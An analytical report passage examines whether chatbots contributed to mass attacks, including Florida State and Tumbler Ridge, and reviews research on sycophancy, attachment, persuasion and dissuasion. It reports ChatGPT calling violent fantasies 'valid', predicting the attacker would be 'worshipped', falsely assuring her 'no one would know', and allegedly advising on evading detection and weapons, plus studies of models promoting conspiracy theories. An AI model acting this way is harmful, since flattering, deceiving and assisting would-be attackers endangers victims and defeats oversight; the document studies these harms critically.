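In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. According to ChatGPT logs obtained by the magazine Mother Jones, the 20-year-old defendant asked a basic question about operating his gun less than three minutes before the shooting, and got a detailed answer. In the preceding months he had written to ChatGPT about being lonely and suicidal. He also worried that he was an "incel", a term for men who define themselves by their failure to find a sexual partner and often blame women for it.

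The answer was trivial information that anyone with an internet connection could have found quickly, so an uplift trial that compared ChatGPT with a search engine would show almost no effect. But if he really didn't know the answer, looking elsewhere would have used up some of the last minutes before the attack, and he might have made a mistake or lost his nerve.

He learned something from ChatGPT's reply only if he didn't already know the answer. If he did, the reply may have reassured him that he was ready. He may also have been stalling, or asking out of habit, as he apparently did about much else in his life, and then the reply may have had no effect on him.

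The distinction between information and reassurance therefore depends on the user's state of mind, which the reply alone can't reveal. Investigators could check whether he had fired that gun before, had asked the same question earlier, or had also looked for the answer elsewhere. Someone who had practised with the gun for weeks would be more likely to want reassurance. Without that evidence, we know only that the chatbot gave him information and may also have made him more confident.

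### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She wounded 27 others before killing herself, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

On 8 December 2026, survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia filed an amended complaint against OpenAI that quotes the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The quotations are better evidence than most allegations in a lawsuit because they come from chat logs. But the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote, and their account of how the replies affected her is still an allegation.

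Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, describes an exchange from spring 2025 in which she wrote that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack. ChatGPT replied that violent thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realise. For most users this would be true and probably kind. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them. The next morning, ChatGPT described fantasies of terrorism and mass destruction as "valid". This looks like sycophancy, because the chatbot agreed with her after she had corrected its harmless interpretation.

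About six months before the attack, she asked ChatGPT whether people would idolise her for it. ABC News reports that ChatGPT at one point predicted that people would see her as "infamous" and that she would be "worshipped" if the death toll reached a certain figure. It also wrote a mock news story and a mock encyclopedia entry based on her wish to kill. Such encouragement could add to motivation, and the mock articles let her rehearse the attack by picturing it as something that had already happened.

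The evidence on target selection is weaker. She asked whether she should attack a large shopping mall in Edmonton, and she discussed a high-rise building in Calgary. In the published exchanges she raised both places herself, and she attacked neither. ChatGPT's final message to her, on the day of the shooting, was about when school shootings tend to happen, but she may already have chosen the school by then.

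One reply is especially hard to interpret. After she mentioned guns and explosives, ChatGPT wrote that she had moved from fantasy to reality and called this dangerous. The reply could be read as a warning, but someone who wanted to be dangerous could also take it as a compliment and become more confident.

The clearest examples concern secrecy. When she talked about attacking the mall and asked what would stop her, the chatbot replied that it would not call the police. It added, "You could tell me anything and no one would know." This was false, because OpenAI could read the conversations and had closed one of her accounts eight months before the attack. She continued on a second account, where, according to the complaint, the chatbot advised her how to avoid detection.

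The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT also advised her on firearms and on causing more deaths, and helped her fix a problem with a homemade gun part that she is believed to have used in the attack. This help could have made the attack deadlier even if she would have attacked anyway, so Tumbler Ridge is a poor example of an attack in which knowledge made no difference.

The public record may understate how much of the help was technical. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that tactical advice and guidance on making weapons or explosives stay under seal, as the plaintiffs had requested. That is a sensible precaution, but it hides only this kind of help, so the published extracts can't reliably show what proportion of the shooter's conversations was encouragement.

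### The friend who also knew

The shooter confided in a person as well as in ChatGPT. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a 30-year-old from Washington state with conspiring to commit murder in a foreign country. *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (Bellisle, 2026) reports that the suspect and the shooter had met online about three years earlier and spoke every day in the six months before the attack.

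Prosecutors allege that the friend gave tactical advice, sent money, explained how to hide their messages and offered to broadcast the attack. The friend also repeatedly promised not to tell anyone. But at other times the friend tried to talk her out of the attack, and in January wrote of hoping she would reconsider.

Much of this is the same help the plaintiffs say ChatGPT gave during some of the same months. The head of the FBI's Seattle office said officials didn't know whether she would have gone through with the attack without the friend's loyalty and willingness to broadcast it. She had few followers and worried that not enough people would watch. Her broadcast lasted about 20 seconds and had one viewer.

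The charge weakens the idea that the plot stayed secret because the attacker confided in a chatbot instead of a person. Another person knew about the plot and allegedly told no one who could have stopped it. The chatbot's replies may still have made the attacker less likely to confide in somebody else, such as a teacher or relative.

### Coding the cases

The table codes each case by channel. "Reported" means a source describes this kind of help, and "alleged" means the source is a lawsuit or an untested accusation. "Possible" means the known facts suggest this kind of help but don't show it. Advice on hiding a plan counts as both information and secrecy.

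| Case | Information | Motivation | Target | Confidence | Rehearsal | Secrecy | Best available source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle | Unknown | Alleged | Unknown | Possible | Possible | Unknown | Researcher's summary of a court case |
| Las Vegas | Reported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Reported | Press summary of investigators' logs |
| Palm Springs | Possible | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Researcher's summary |
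| Florida State | Reported | Unknown | Unknown | Possible | Unknown | Unknown | Chat logs obtained by a magazine |
| Pirkkala | Reported | Possible | Unknown | Unknown | Possible | Unknown | Press summary of a research group's analysis |
| Tira | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Researcher's summary |
| Tumbler Ridge | Alleged | Alleged | Possible | Possible | Alleged | Alleged | Lawsuit quoting chat logs |

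Information is the most common code, even though only two of the seven attacks were bombings. People who already knew enough still asked practical questions. This seems to count against the view that chatbots mainly contribute something other than knowledge to simple attacks, but asking a question doesn't show that the answer made any difference. Practical questions are also the easiest to recognise. An investigator searching a phone will notice a question about weapons at once, whereas encouragement may be spread across months of ordinary conversation.

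Tumbler Ridge is the only case with no "unknown" entries, and it also has the most published conversation. The "unknown" entries in the other cases reflect missing evidence and don't show that those chatbots gave no encouragement.

### Why the cases can't settle causation

People now use chatbots for all sorts of things, so some attackers will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on violence. What matters is whether attackers use them more than similar people who don't attack. Let v be the share of attackers who use chatbots and u the share among those similar people. The odds ratio is

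R = [v / (1 − v)] / [u / (1 − u)].

Because attacks are rare, R is close to a user's risk of attacking divided by a non-user's. If u and v are both 60 percent, R is 1, and chatbots would have made no overall difference even though six in ten attackers would leave chat logs, some of them very disturbing.

Suppose instead that v is 75 percent, so R is 2. If users and non-users were otherwise alike, about half of the attackers who used chatbots would not have attacked without them, because the share due to chatbots is (R − 1) / R. But the two groups may well differ in other ways. Lonely people, for example, might talk to chatbots more and also be more likely to attack, in which case R would exceed 1 even if chatbots had no effect.

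The seven cases can't supply either number. They are on the list because the attackers used chatbots, so v among them is 100 percent by construction. They also exclude anyone whom a chatbot talked out of an attack and the many users who describe violent fantasies but never hurt anybody. For example, a Texas teenager who imagined a school shooting with ChatGPT is not known to have attacked anyone. OpenAI discussed the case internally.

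Threat assessors see some of these missing people. Several told Mother Jones that chatbots make it far easier for a troubled person to move from violent thoughts towards action. They also described cases in which others intervened in time. Their opinion deserves some weight because they know the people involved, but outsiders can't check confidential cases, and assessors mostly meet users whose behaviour has already alarmed someone.

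Lawsuits add another kind of selection. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case are trying to show that OpenAI was negligent, so they have an incentive to quote the worst replies, and OpenAI has the opposite incentive. If a complaint quoted 20 of the 2,000 replies a user received, a reader couldn't tell whether the other 1,980 included hundreds of refusals and suggestions to get help or hundreds more replies like the ones quoted.

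Even with a complete log, it would be hard to judge a chatbot's contribution when a person had more than one source of encouragement. Suppose that either the friend or ChatGPT would have been enough to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker going. Removing only one of them would then have changed nothing, but removing both might have prevented the attack. A "but for" test, which asks whether she would have attacked without a given source, would therefore wrongly suggest that neither contributed.

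### What a counterfactual judgement would need

The first requirement is to specify what would have replaced the actual conversations. The attacker might have had no chatbot, one that refused, or one that tried to change their mind, and these could lead to different results. In Tumbler Ridge, the attacker kept using ChatGPT after losing one account, so a single refusal might have achieved little. A chatbot that kept urging her to talk to someone might have done more, although the friend's occasional attempts at dissuasion evidently weren't enough.

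To judge one attacker's case, investigators would need all of the person's chatbot conversations, with dates and refusals, as well as their searches and their messages to other people. Investigators could then apply the same test as for IS handlers and check whether the person's plans changed soon after particular replies.

We can't apply that test to the Tumbler Ridge extracts. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT engaged with the shooter's violent fantasies for more than a year before the shooting, so the exchange from spring 2025 was not their first on the subject. She often told her friend that she planned to kill relatives and others because she felt mistreated. That grievance may have predated the conversations with ChatGPT, or the conversations may have strengthened it. The published record has too few dates to tell.

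Researchers would need a comparison group to learn how often chatbots cause attacks, and most studies of attackers lack one. In a case-control study, they would match each attacker with similar people who did not attack, and compare both groups' chatbot conversations. This design suits rare events because it doesn't require following millions of users until a few of them attack. Chatbot companies hold much of the necessary data, though matching people on their grievances would also require police or clinical records.

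### The lawsuits and the Florida criminal inquiry

The courts are dealing with narrower questions. The families in the Tumbler Ridge case accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT to the police. That claim could succeed if a report would probably have led someone to stop her, even if ChatGPT did not influence her wish to attack. It could fail if the law gave OpenAI no duty to report, however harmful the replies were.

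In September 2026, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking the court to dismiss the suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A few days later, British Columbia announced its own suit in California. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

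Mother Jones published an account of the conversations that same week. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the article did not describe its sources. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the logs secret, partly because so much of their content was already known. Her order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. The plaintiffs filed their amended complaint five days later.

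OpenAI called the massacre an "unspeakable tragedy" and said it had improved how ChatGPT responds to distress and how the company assesses threats of violence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for the failure to alert the police. The apology was not an admission that the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT caused the attack.

In the Florida case, the widow of a man killed in the shooting says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also relied on the First Amendment, but the widow argued in October 2026 that it does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

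The defence that OpenAI could not have known the suspect's intentions is fairly strong for his last question about the gun, which many lawful owners might ask. It is weaker if his earlier messages revealed those intentions, which can't be judged without the full logs. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it found an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to the police. By May 2026 the company was also facing a criminal inquiry in Florida. It denies wrongdoing.

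In mid-October 2026, a judge ordered the friend in the Tumbler Ridge case detained before trial. The friend had not yet entered a plea. The defence lawyer had argued for release, pointing out that federal agents first interviewed the friend days after the attack and made no arrest for seven months, according to Johnson (2026), in *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting is ordered detained*. A trial could reveal more dated messages, which could show more clearly what the attacker had already decided before she asked ChatGPT.

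## Motivation

Someone who knows how to stab a person still needs a reason to do it, and most people have strong reasons not to. A chatbot could create a wish to attack, strengthen a wish the person already has, or remove something holding them back. These are three separate claims that need different evidence, though people who write about AI and radicalisation often treat them as one.

### Creating a wish, strengthening it or removing a restraint

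To show that a chatbot created a person's wish to commit violence, an investigator would need to find that the person had no violent intentions before the conversations began and that the idea first came up during those conversations. Someone who mentioned a massacre in their first week of using the chatbot would not meet this standard. The investigator would also have to rule out other sources of the idea, which is hard with anyone who spends most of the day online.

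The strengthening of a violent wish is easier to observe, because conversations can record the wish over time. The person might raise it more often after encouraging replies, or move from "someday" to a date. But violent wishes also grow and fade on their own, so proving that a chatbot strengthened one would require a comparison with similar people who had the same wish but didn't use a chatbot.

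A restraint can be moral reluctance, fear of prison or death, or love for someone the attack would hurt. The evidence has to show what the restraint was and when it disappeared. Suppose a man writes for months that he could never do this to his sister, then stops mentioning her after the chatbot tells him that she has abandoned him. He may have lost this restraint without any change in his hatred of his intended victims.

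In the formula for expected harm, creating a wish raises N, the number of people seriously considering an attack. The other two effects raise q, the share of them who would go ahead. As a simplification, suppose that a person's wish and restraint are both measured from 0 to 100, and that people attack when the wish is stronger. Someone with a wish of 60 and a restraint of 65 would not attack. They would if the wish rose by 6 points or the restraint fell by 6, but a survey asking whether violence is justified might miss the fall in restraint. Neither change would matter for someone with the same restraint and a wish of 5. Because we don't know how many people have a wish almost as strong as their restraint, we can't infer much about attacks from an average shift in opinion.

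Few public cases support the claim that chatbots create the wish to kill. *You Talkin’ to Me?* (Allen, 2025) describes the chatbot as a mirror that compounds vulnerabilities people already have. Allen considers radicalisation by chatbot exceedingly rare, but expects more cases as more people use AI in their everyday lives. The closest to an exception is a 17-year-old French suspect in a foiled jihadist plot, who says that ChatGPT partly radicalised him, though he has an obvious motive for blaming a chatbot. Allen also describes a man in Connecticut who killed his mother because he believed she had spied on him and tried to poison him. His AI companion allegedly fed this paranoia. If so, it helped supply the grievance, which comes close to creating the wish to kill, although the paranoia may have come first.

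### Varga's five mechanisms

*The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how an ordinary chatbot might move someone towards violence. Varga argues that this can happen when the chatbot works as its developers intended and no extremist is directing it. He has a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason to check his claims but not to dismiss them. His firm's product, CATDAMS, monitors people's conversations with AI for signs of manipulation and radicalisation, and his article recommends that platforms do this kind of monitoring.

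Varga acknowledges that some of his mechanisms rest on documented properties of AI systems, while others extend ideas from research on radicalisation and influence. The table separates the two.

| Mechanism | Varga's claim | What studies have documented | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | The chatbot endorses a grievance that friends would question | Models side with users more often than people do, and this affects how users judge everyday conflicts | That it moves anyone towards violence |
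| Attachment | The user bonds with the chatbot, which comes to resemble a handler | Weeks of contact with a friendly chatbot increase attachment | That the chatbot gains a handler's influence |
| Gradual normalisation | Each conversation starts from the extreme point that the last one reached | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Invisibility | Nobody outside the conversation sees the change | The conversations are private, though companies can often read them | That nobody else notices |
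| Beliefs that feel self-authored | The user mistakes the chatbot's influence for their own reasoning | Nothing directly | All of it |

Invisibility belongs on the list because other people's objections restrain attackers, and people can't object to what they don't know about. It doesn't itself give anyone a reason to attack. Tumbler Ridge is a poor example of invisibility, since both OpenAI and a friend knew something of what the attacker was thinking.

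### Validation

The best evidence on validation comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). When asked for advice, the 11 models tested endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of requests came from an online forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of these.

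The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real past conflict with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair. It made no difference whether participants thought the reply came from a human or an AI.

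The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deliberately asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing people, and refusing to apologise to a flatmate is very far from killing someone. Its exploratory analysis of the replies may be more relevant to violence than the headline results. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and paid less attention to that person's point of view. Thinking of a victim as a person is a restraint on violence, so validation might weaken that restraint in this way, but nobody has tested this with a violent grievance.

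It is also unclear what caused the difference. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic reply told people that they were in the wrong, so flattery may have made one group surer of themselves, or criticism may have made the other group humbler. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more and was no worse at seeing that person's side. The two teams measured different things, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that much of the effect may come from the absence of criticism. If so, a neutral chatbot would also be a poor substitute for a friend who argues.

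The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

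Their certainty in their views did not rise from one session to the next, and it was no higher than in the neutral group. If gradual normalisation were a strong general effect, we would expect some rise. But this is a weak test of Varga's idea, because the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions and the topics were ones such as careers and habits.

The evidence that bears most directly on violence is the least representative. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by chatbot use, by their own or their families' account. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. About a third of the time that someone told a chatbot about thoughts of violence, it replied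 with encouragement.

This shows that chatbots sometimes encourage violent thoughts in people who are seriously unwell. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so we can't infer from them how often this happens among users in general. A reply that encouraged a violent thought also may not have made it stronger.

### Attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on attachment. The experiment used versions of a model altered internally to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

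The friendlier versions left people 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than the colder versions did, and made them feel 10 points more understood by the AI. At first, people also found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging. By the twentieth session this lead had shrunk to 4 points, but sadness at parting had grown, so people were becoming attached to the friendlier versions while enjoying them less.

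Varga compares this kind of bond to the one between an intelligence officer and an informant, and notes that the Windsor Castle attacker exchanged about five thousand messages with his chatbot. Attachment explains why someone would keep coming back, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do what the chatbot suggested. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, was only 2.7 points higher with the friendlier versions.

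### Changing opinions

A sycophantic chatbot encourages what the user is already inclined to think or do, whereas persuasion experiments measure what happens when researchers instruct a chatbot to change someone's mind. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

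The average shift was about 9 points. The estimated shift for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions was 16 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. In one experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. This is evidence against the common fear that a chatbot persuades by finding a user's psychological weaknesses, at least within a single conversation.

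In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite competitive debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. The advantage came from speed and volume, because an AI limited to human typing speeds and message lengths only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Nobody has compared a chatbot with a friend or an admired militant. That comparison matters most here, because IS handlers did not rely on winning policy debates.

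Agreeing slightly more with a policy is far from committing violence. Believing a conspiracy theory is somewhat closer, because a theory about secret enemies can supply both a grievance and someone to blame. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against that theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0-to-100 scale. The models had permission to lie in every row except the third.

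| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. A developer's choices therefore partly determine whether its chatbot will talk people into false beliefs. The new beliefs were also easy to undo. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

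These participants were undecided, which makes them easier to persuade than committed believers. Even so, after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Arguing against the theories cut that share by 24 points across the four models. If many people won't post about a new belief on social media, we should be slow to assume they would hurt someone over it.

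### From opinion to action

The most relevant persuasion study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured what people did. AI models asked British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a seven-minute conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

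The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. These figures come from only 15 and eight versions, respectively, so they don't rule out a moderate correlation. But giving people a lot of information, the best way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures.

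The conversations changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This resembles the gap between the pyramids of opinion and action described earlier. By analogy, a chatbot would be more likely to push a sympathiser into acting than to turn an indifferent person into an attacker. That fits strengthening an existing wish to attack, or removing a restraint, much better than creating the wish.

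The analogy is weak, though, because signing a petition is legal, respectable and quick. The researchers also offered participants a tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, and the conversations added only 2.3 clicks. Even that effect was no longer significant when they left out one of the eight petitions. Persuasion may weaken quickly as an act becomes more demanding, and an attack is far more demanding than any legal act.

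### The case that chatbots will change little

Radicalisation has always been mostly social. People adopt violent causes through friends, relatives, groups and events in their lives, and technology has usually helped the process along without starting it. This also applies to the lone actors in earlier studies, many of whom were active in extremist circles.

Media scholars long ago gave up the idea that a message can inject a belief into a passive audience. People ignore most of what they see, interpret the rest through what they already think, and talk it over with others. Earlier fears that precisely targeted advertising would sway whole electorates turned out to be exaggerated. Even in large volumes, AI-written propaganda also has to compete for attention with everything else people see. There is very little evidence that chatbots have radicalised people automatically, though writers have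 described plenty of scenarios in which they do.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who expects terrorist groups to mass-produce recruits with AI, and it also casts doubt on the claim of creation. It applies less well to a private relationship that lasts for months, because most of the research concerns messages sent to an audience. A person who confides in a chatbot every night has started the conversation and is paying attention. Friends can't help interpret what the chatbot writes if they never see it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt nearly as well understood by a sycophantic chatbot as by the people in their lives, so the chatbot may become part of the social process that is supposed to limit its influence.

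Some of the evidence on longer relationships still supports the sceptics. In the four-week trial, letting the model remember earlier conversations made it no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and the benefits of emotional conversations wore off. People may get bored with their chatbots, and those who don't may be unusual in ways that matter more than the chatbot does.

None of these experiments exposed anyone to a chatbot for longer than four weeks, and none selected people with a violent grievance. The lack of evidence for chatbot radicalisation is therefore partly due to a lack of research. Nobody has measured the effects of months of use, so they can't be cited as evidence of radicalisation either.

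### Talking people out of violence

A chatbot that can strengthen a motive for violence can presumably weaken one too. In the conspiracy experiments, the average effects were roughly the same size in both directions, but very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against a theory. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7 percent moved that far towards it.

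*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) is the closest anyone has come to testing dissuasion. Within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the researchers recruited Americans who held conspiracy theories about the event. Some talked to an AI that tried to change their minds. Others read a list of facts or debated with an AI whether cats or dogs make better companions.

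Talking to the persuasive AI for about seven minutes lowered people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting, compared with the chat about pets. In the Kirk experiment, the researchers also asked whether violence, threats and harassment against political opponents were justified. The persuasive AI made no difference to the answers, with average support at 12.1 out of 100 among those who had talked to it and 12.0 among those who had discussed pets.

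With averages that low, support could not have fallen much further. The AI also argued about who was behind a shooting and did not try to change anyone's view of violence. A fair test would recruit people who score 60 or 70 on such questions and have the AI address violence directly.

Researchers are also studying which features of these conversations matter. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares versions in which the AI only informs people, warns them that it intends to change their minds, or treats the exchange as a debate. According to Costello and colleagues, experiments of this kind have found that facts and evidence matter most. This suggests that the conversations could help someone whose grievance rests on a false story. They may not help with most of the shooters in the FBI's study, who had personal grievances, because a grievance over a lost job or marriage need not involve any factual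 error.

Another approach is to reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes talking about immigration with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Reducing animosity could restore a restraint on violence by making opponents seem more like ordinary people, though people who dislike their opponents less don't necessarily reject violence against them.

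The petition results are another reason for hope, because the AI was best at getting people to act on something they already believed. Many would-be attackers have doubts, attachments or, like the Copenhagen gunman, a wish for help. A chatbot could try to dissuade them by repeatedly bringing these up, without having to win an argument about ideology.

Experiments assign people to a chatbot that disagrees with them, but in ordinary life users choose their chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Someone looking for approval of an attack can leave a chatbot that objects. However, a person who would never speak to a counsellor may already be telling a chatbot everything, which gives it a chance to dissuade them that no counter-extremism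 programme has.

Chatbots may talk some people out of an attack and tip others into one, and the net effect is what matters. Suppose that 1,000 people who are considering an attack talk to chatbots, and that 10 of them would have attacked anyway. If the chatbots talk four of those 10 out of it and tip three of the other 990 into it, there will be nine attacks instead of 10. Investigators would find disturbing chat logs after some of the nine, and chatbots would have caused three of them. The four people who changed their minds would probably go unnoticed.

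Companies could measure how well their chatbots dissuade people from violence without encouraging anyone to commit it. When users disclose violent thoughts, a company could randomly give them one of two responses, both of which discourage violence, and compare what they write over the following weeks. One response might be a refusal with a helpline number, and the other might keep the person talking about what they would lose by acting. The result would show which response reduces talk of violence more, although some people might just stop mentioning it or move to another chatbot.

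## Target selection

A person angry enough to hurt somebody still has to decide whom to hurt and where. A chatbot could help with that decision in three ways. It could look up a public fact, such as the address of an organisation the person has already chosen. It could help turn a vague grievance, say against "the elites", into a wish to attack a particular person or place. Or it could help judge which of several targets the person would be able to attack.

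Only looking up the target is plainly a matter of information. The lookup has a right answer, which a search engine would usually find too, so an uplift trial could test it. Judging feasibility depends partly on facts about the place and partly on the person's nerve, skill and willingness to face the consequences. A chatbot that judged feasibility well would make attacks more likely to succeed, and a trial could in principle measure that too. But a trial couldn't score how someone narrows a grievance to a target, because there is no right answer. Someone who is furious about losing their home, for example, might blame a bank, a landlord or a judge.

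An AI assistant can help someone choose a victim without giving him any new facts. In a hypothetical town, a man has read a free directory that contains every fact about every resident. He hates "the people who run this place", and the directory lists 1,024 of them. The assistant asks whom he resents most, reminds him of what he said last week, and strikes off names until one is left. After an hour, he has chosen a victim but learned nothing about the town, so a trial measuring knowledge uplift would show no effect.

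Narrowing 1,024 names to one takes log₂(1,024) = 10 bits of information in the mathematical sense, or ten yes-or-no answers, and the man supplied those answers himself. Even if the assistant had picked the name, he would have learned no more than if he had picked it with ten coin tosses. But the assistant, unlike a coin, could make him feel that the choice follows from his grievance. That feeling might make him more likely to go through with an attack, though nobody has tested this. In the formula for expected harm, this would raise q, the share of people who go ahead, and not c, the share who know enough.

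In real conversations, someone who discusses options with a chatbot will usually learn some facts too, and an investigator would have to work out which options the person already had in mind.

### How attackers have chosen

Most of the 63 active shooters in the FBI's study probably needed little help choosing a target. Silver and colleagues found that 46 of them (73 percent) had a known connection to the place they attacked. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 attacked their current or former school, and 19 of the 55 adults attacked a current or former workplace.

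Only nine shooters had approached or watched their target beforehand, and only six had researched the site. Silver and colleagues think the shooters already knew the people and places, and so could learn what they wanted during an ordinary day. They reject the alternative, that shooters plan carelessly, because it contradicts the FBI's experience with such cases. Shooters with no known connection to the site did more of both kinds of preparation, which supports the researchers' explanation. It remains an inference, though, because someone who looks around their own office leaves no evidence for the police to find.

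In 40 of the 63 cases, the shooter targeted at least one specific person or group. More than half of those 40 shooters had already threatened or confronted the target, almost always in person. Many of them probably didn't have to choose a target separately, because their grievance was already against someone in particular, such as a supervisor. In about a third of the 63 cases, none of the people shot had any connection to the shooter or the grievance.

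Lone-actor terrorists tend to attack close to home, even though their grievances tend to be less personal, which might lead one to expect more distant targets. In *Lone Actor Terrorists*, Marchment, Bouhana and Gill (2020) measured the straight-line distance between home and target for 122 attacks by 70 people in Europe and the United States. Attacks became rarer as the distance grew, a pattern that criminologists call distance decay and also find in ordinary crime. In Europe, 70 percent of the attacks were within five miles of the attacker's home.

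If possible targets were spread evenly and attackers ignored distance, three quarters of the attacks within ten miles would happen between five and ten miles away, because a circle with a five-mile radius has a quarter of the area of one with a ten-mile radius. But targets aren't spread evenly. Someone who lives in a city centre has many people and buildings nearby, so the pattern may partly reflect where targets are. Some people also attacked several times, so a few of them could have a large effect on the percentages.

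Marchment and Gill, in *Modelling the spatial decision making of terrorists*, analyse geography better because they also consider the areas that attackers passed over. They studied 150 attacks in Belfast between 1969 and 1989 by 127 members of the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican armed group. Their discrete choice model estimates how each feature of an area changes the chance that an attacker picks it over the alternatives. Members were still less likely to choose areas further from their homes. This result may not apply to isolated people, because the attackers belonged to an organisation fighting in its own city.

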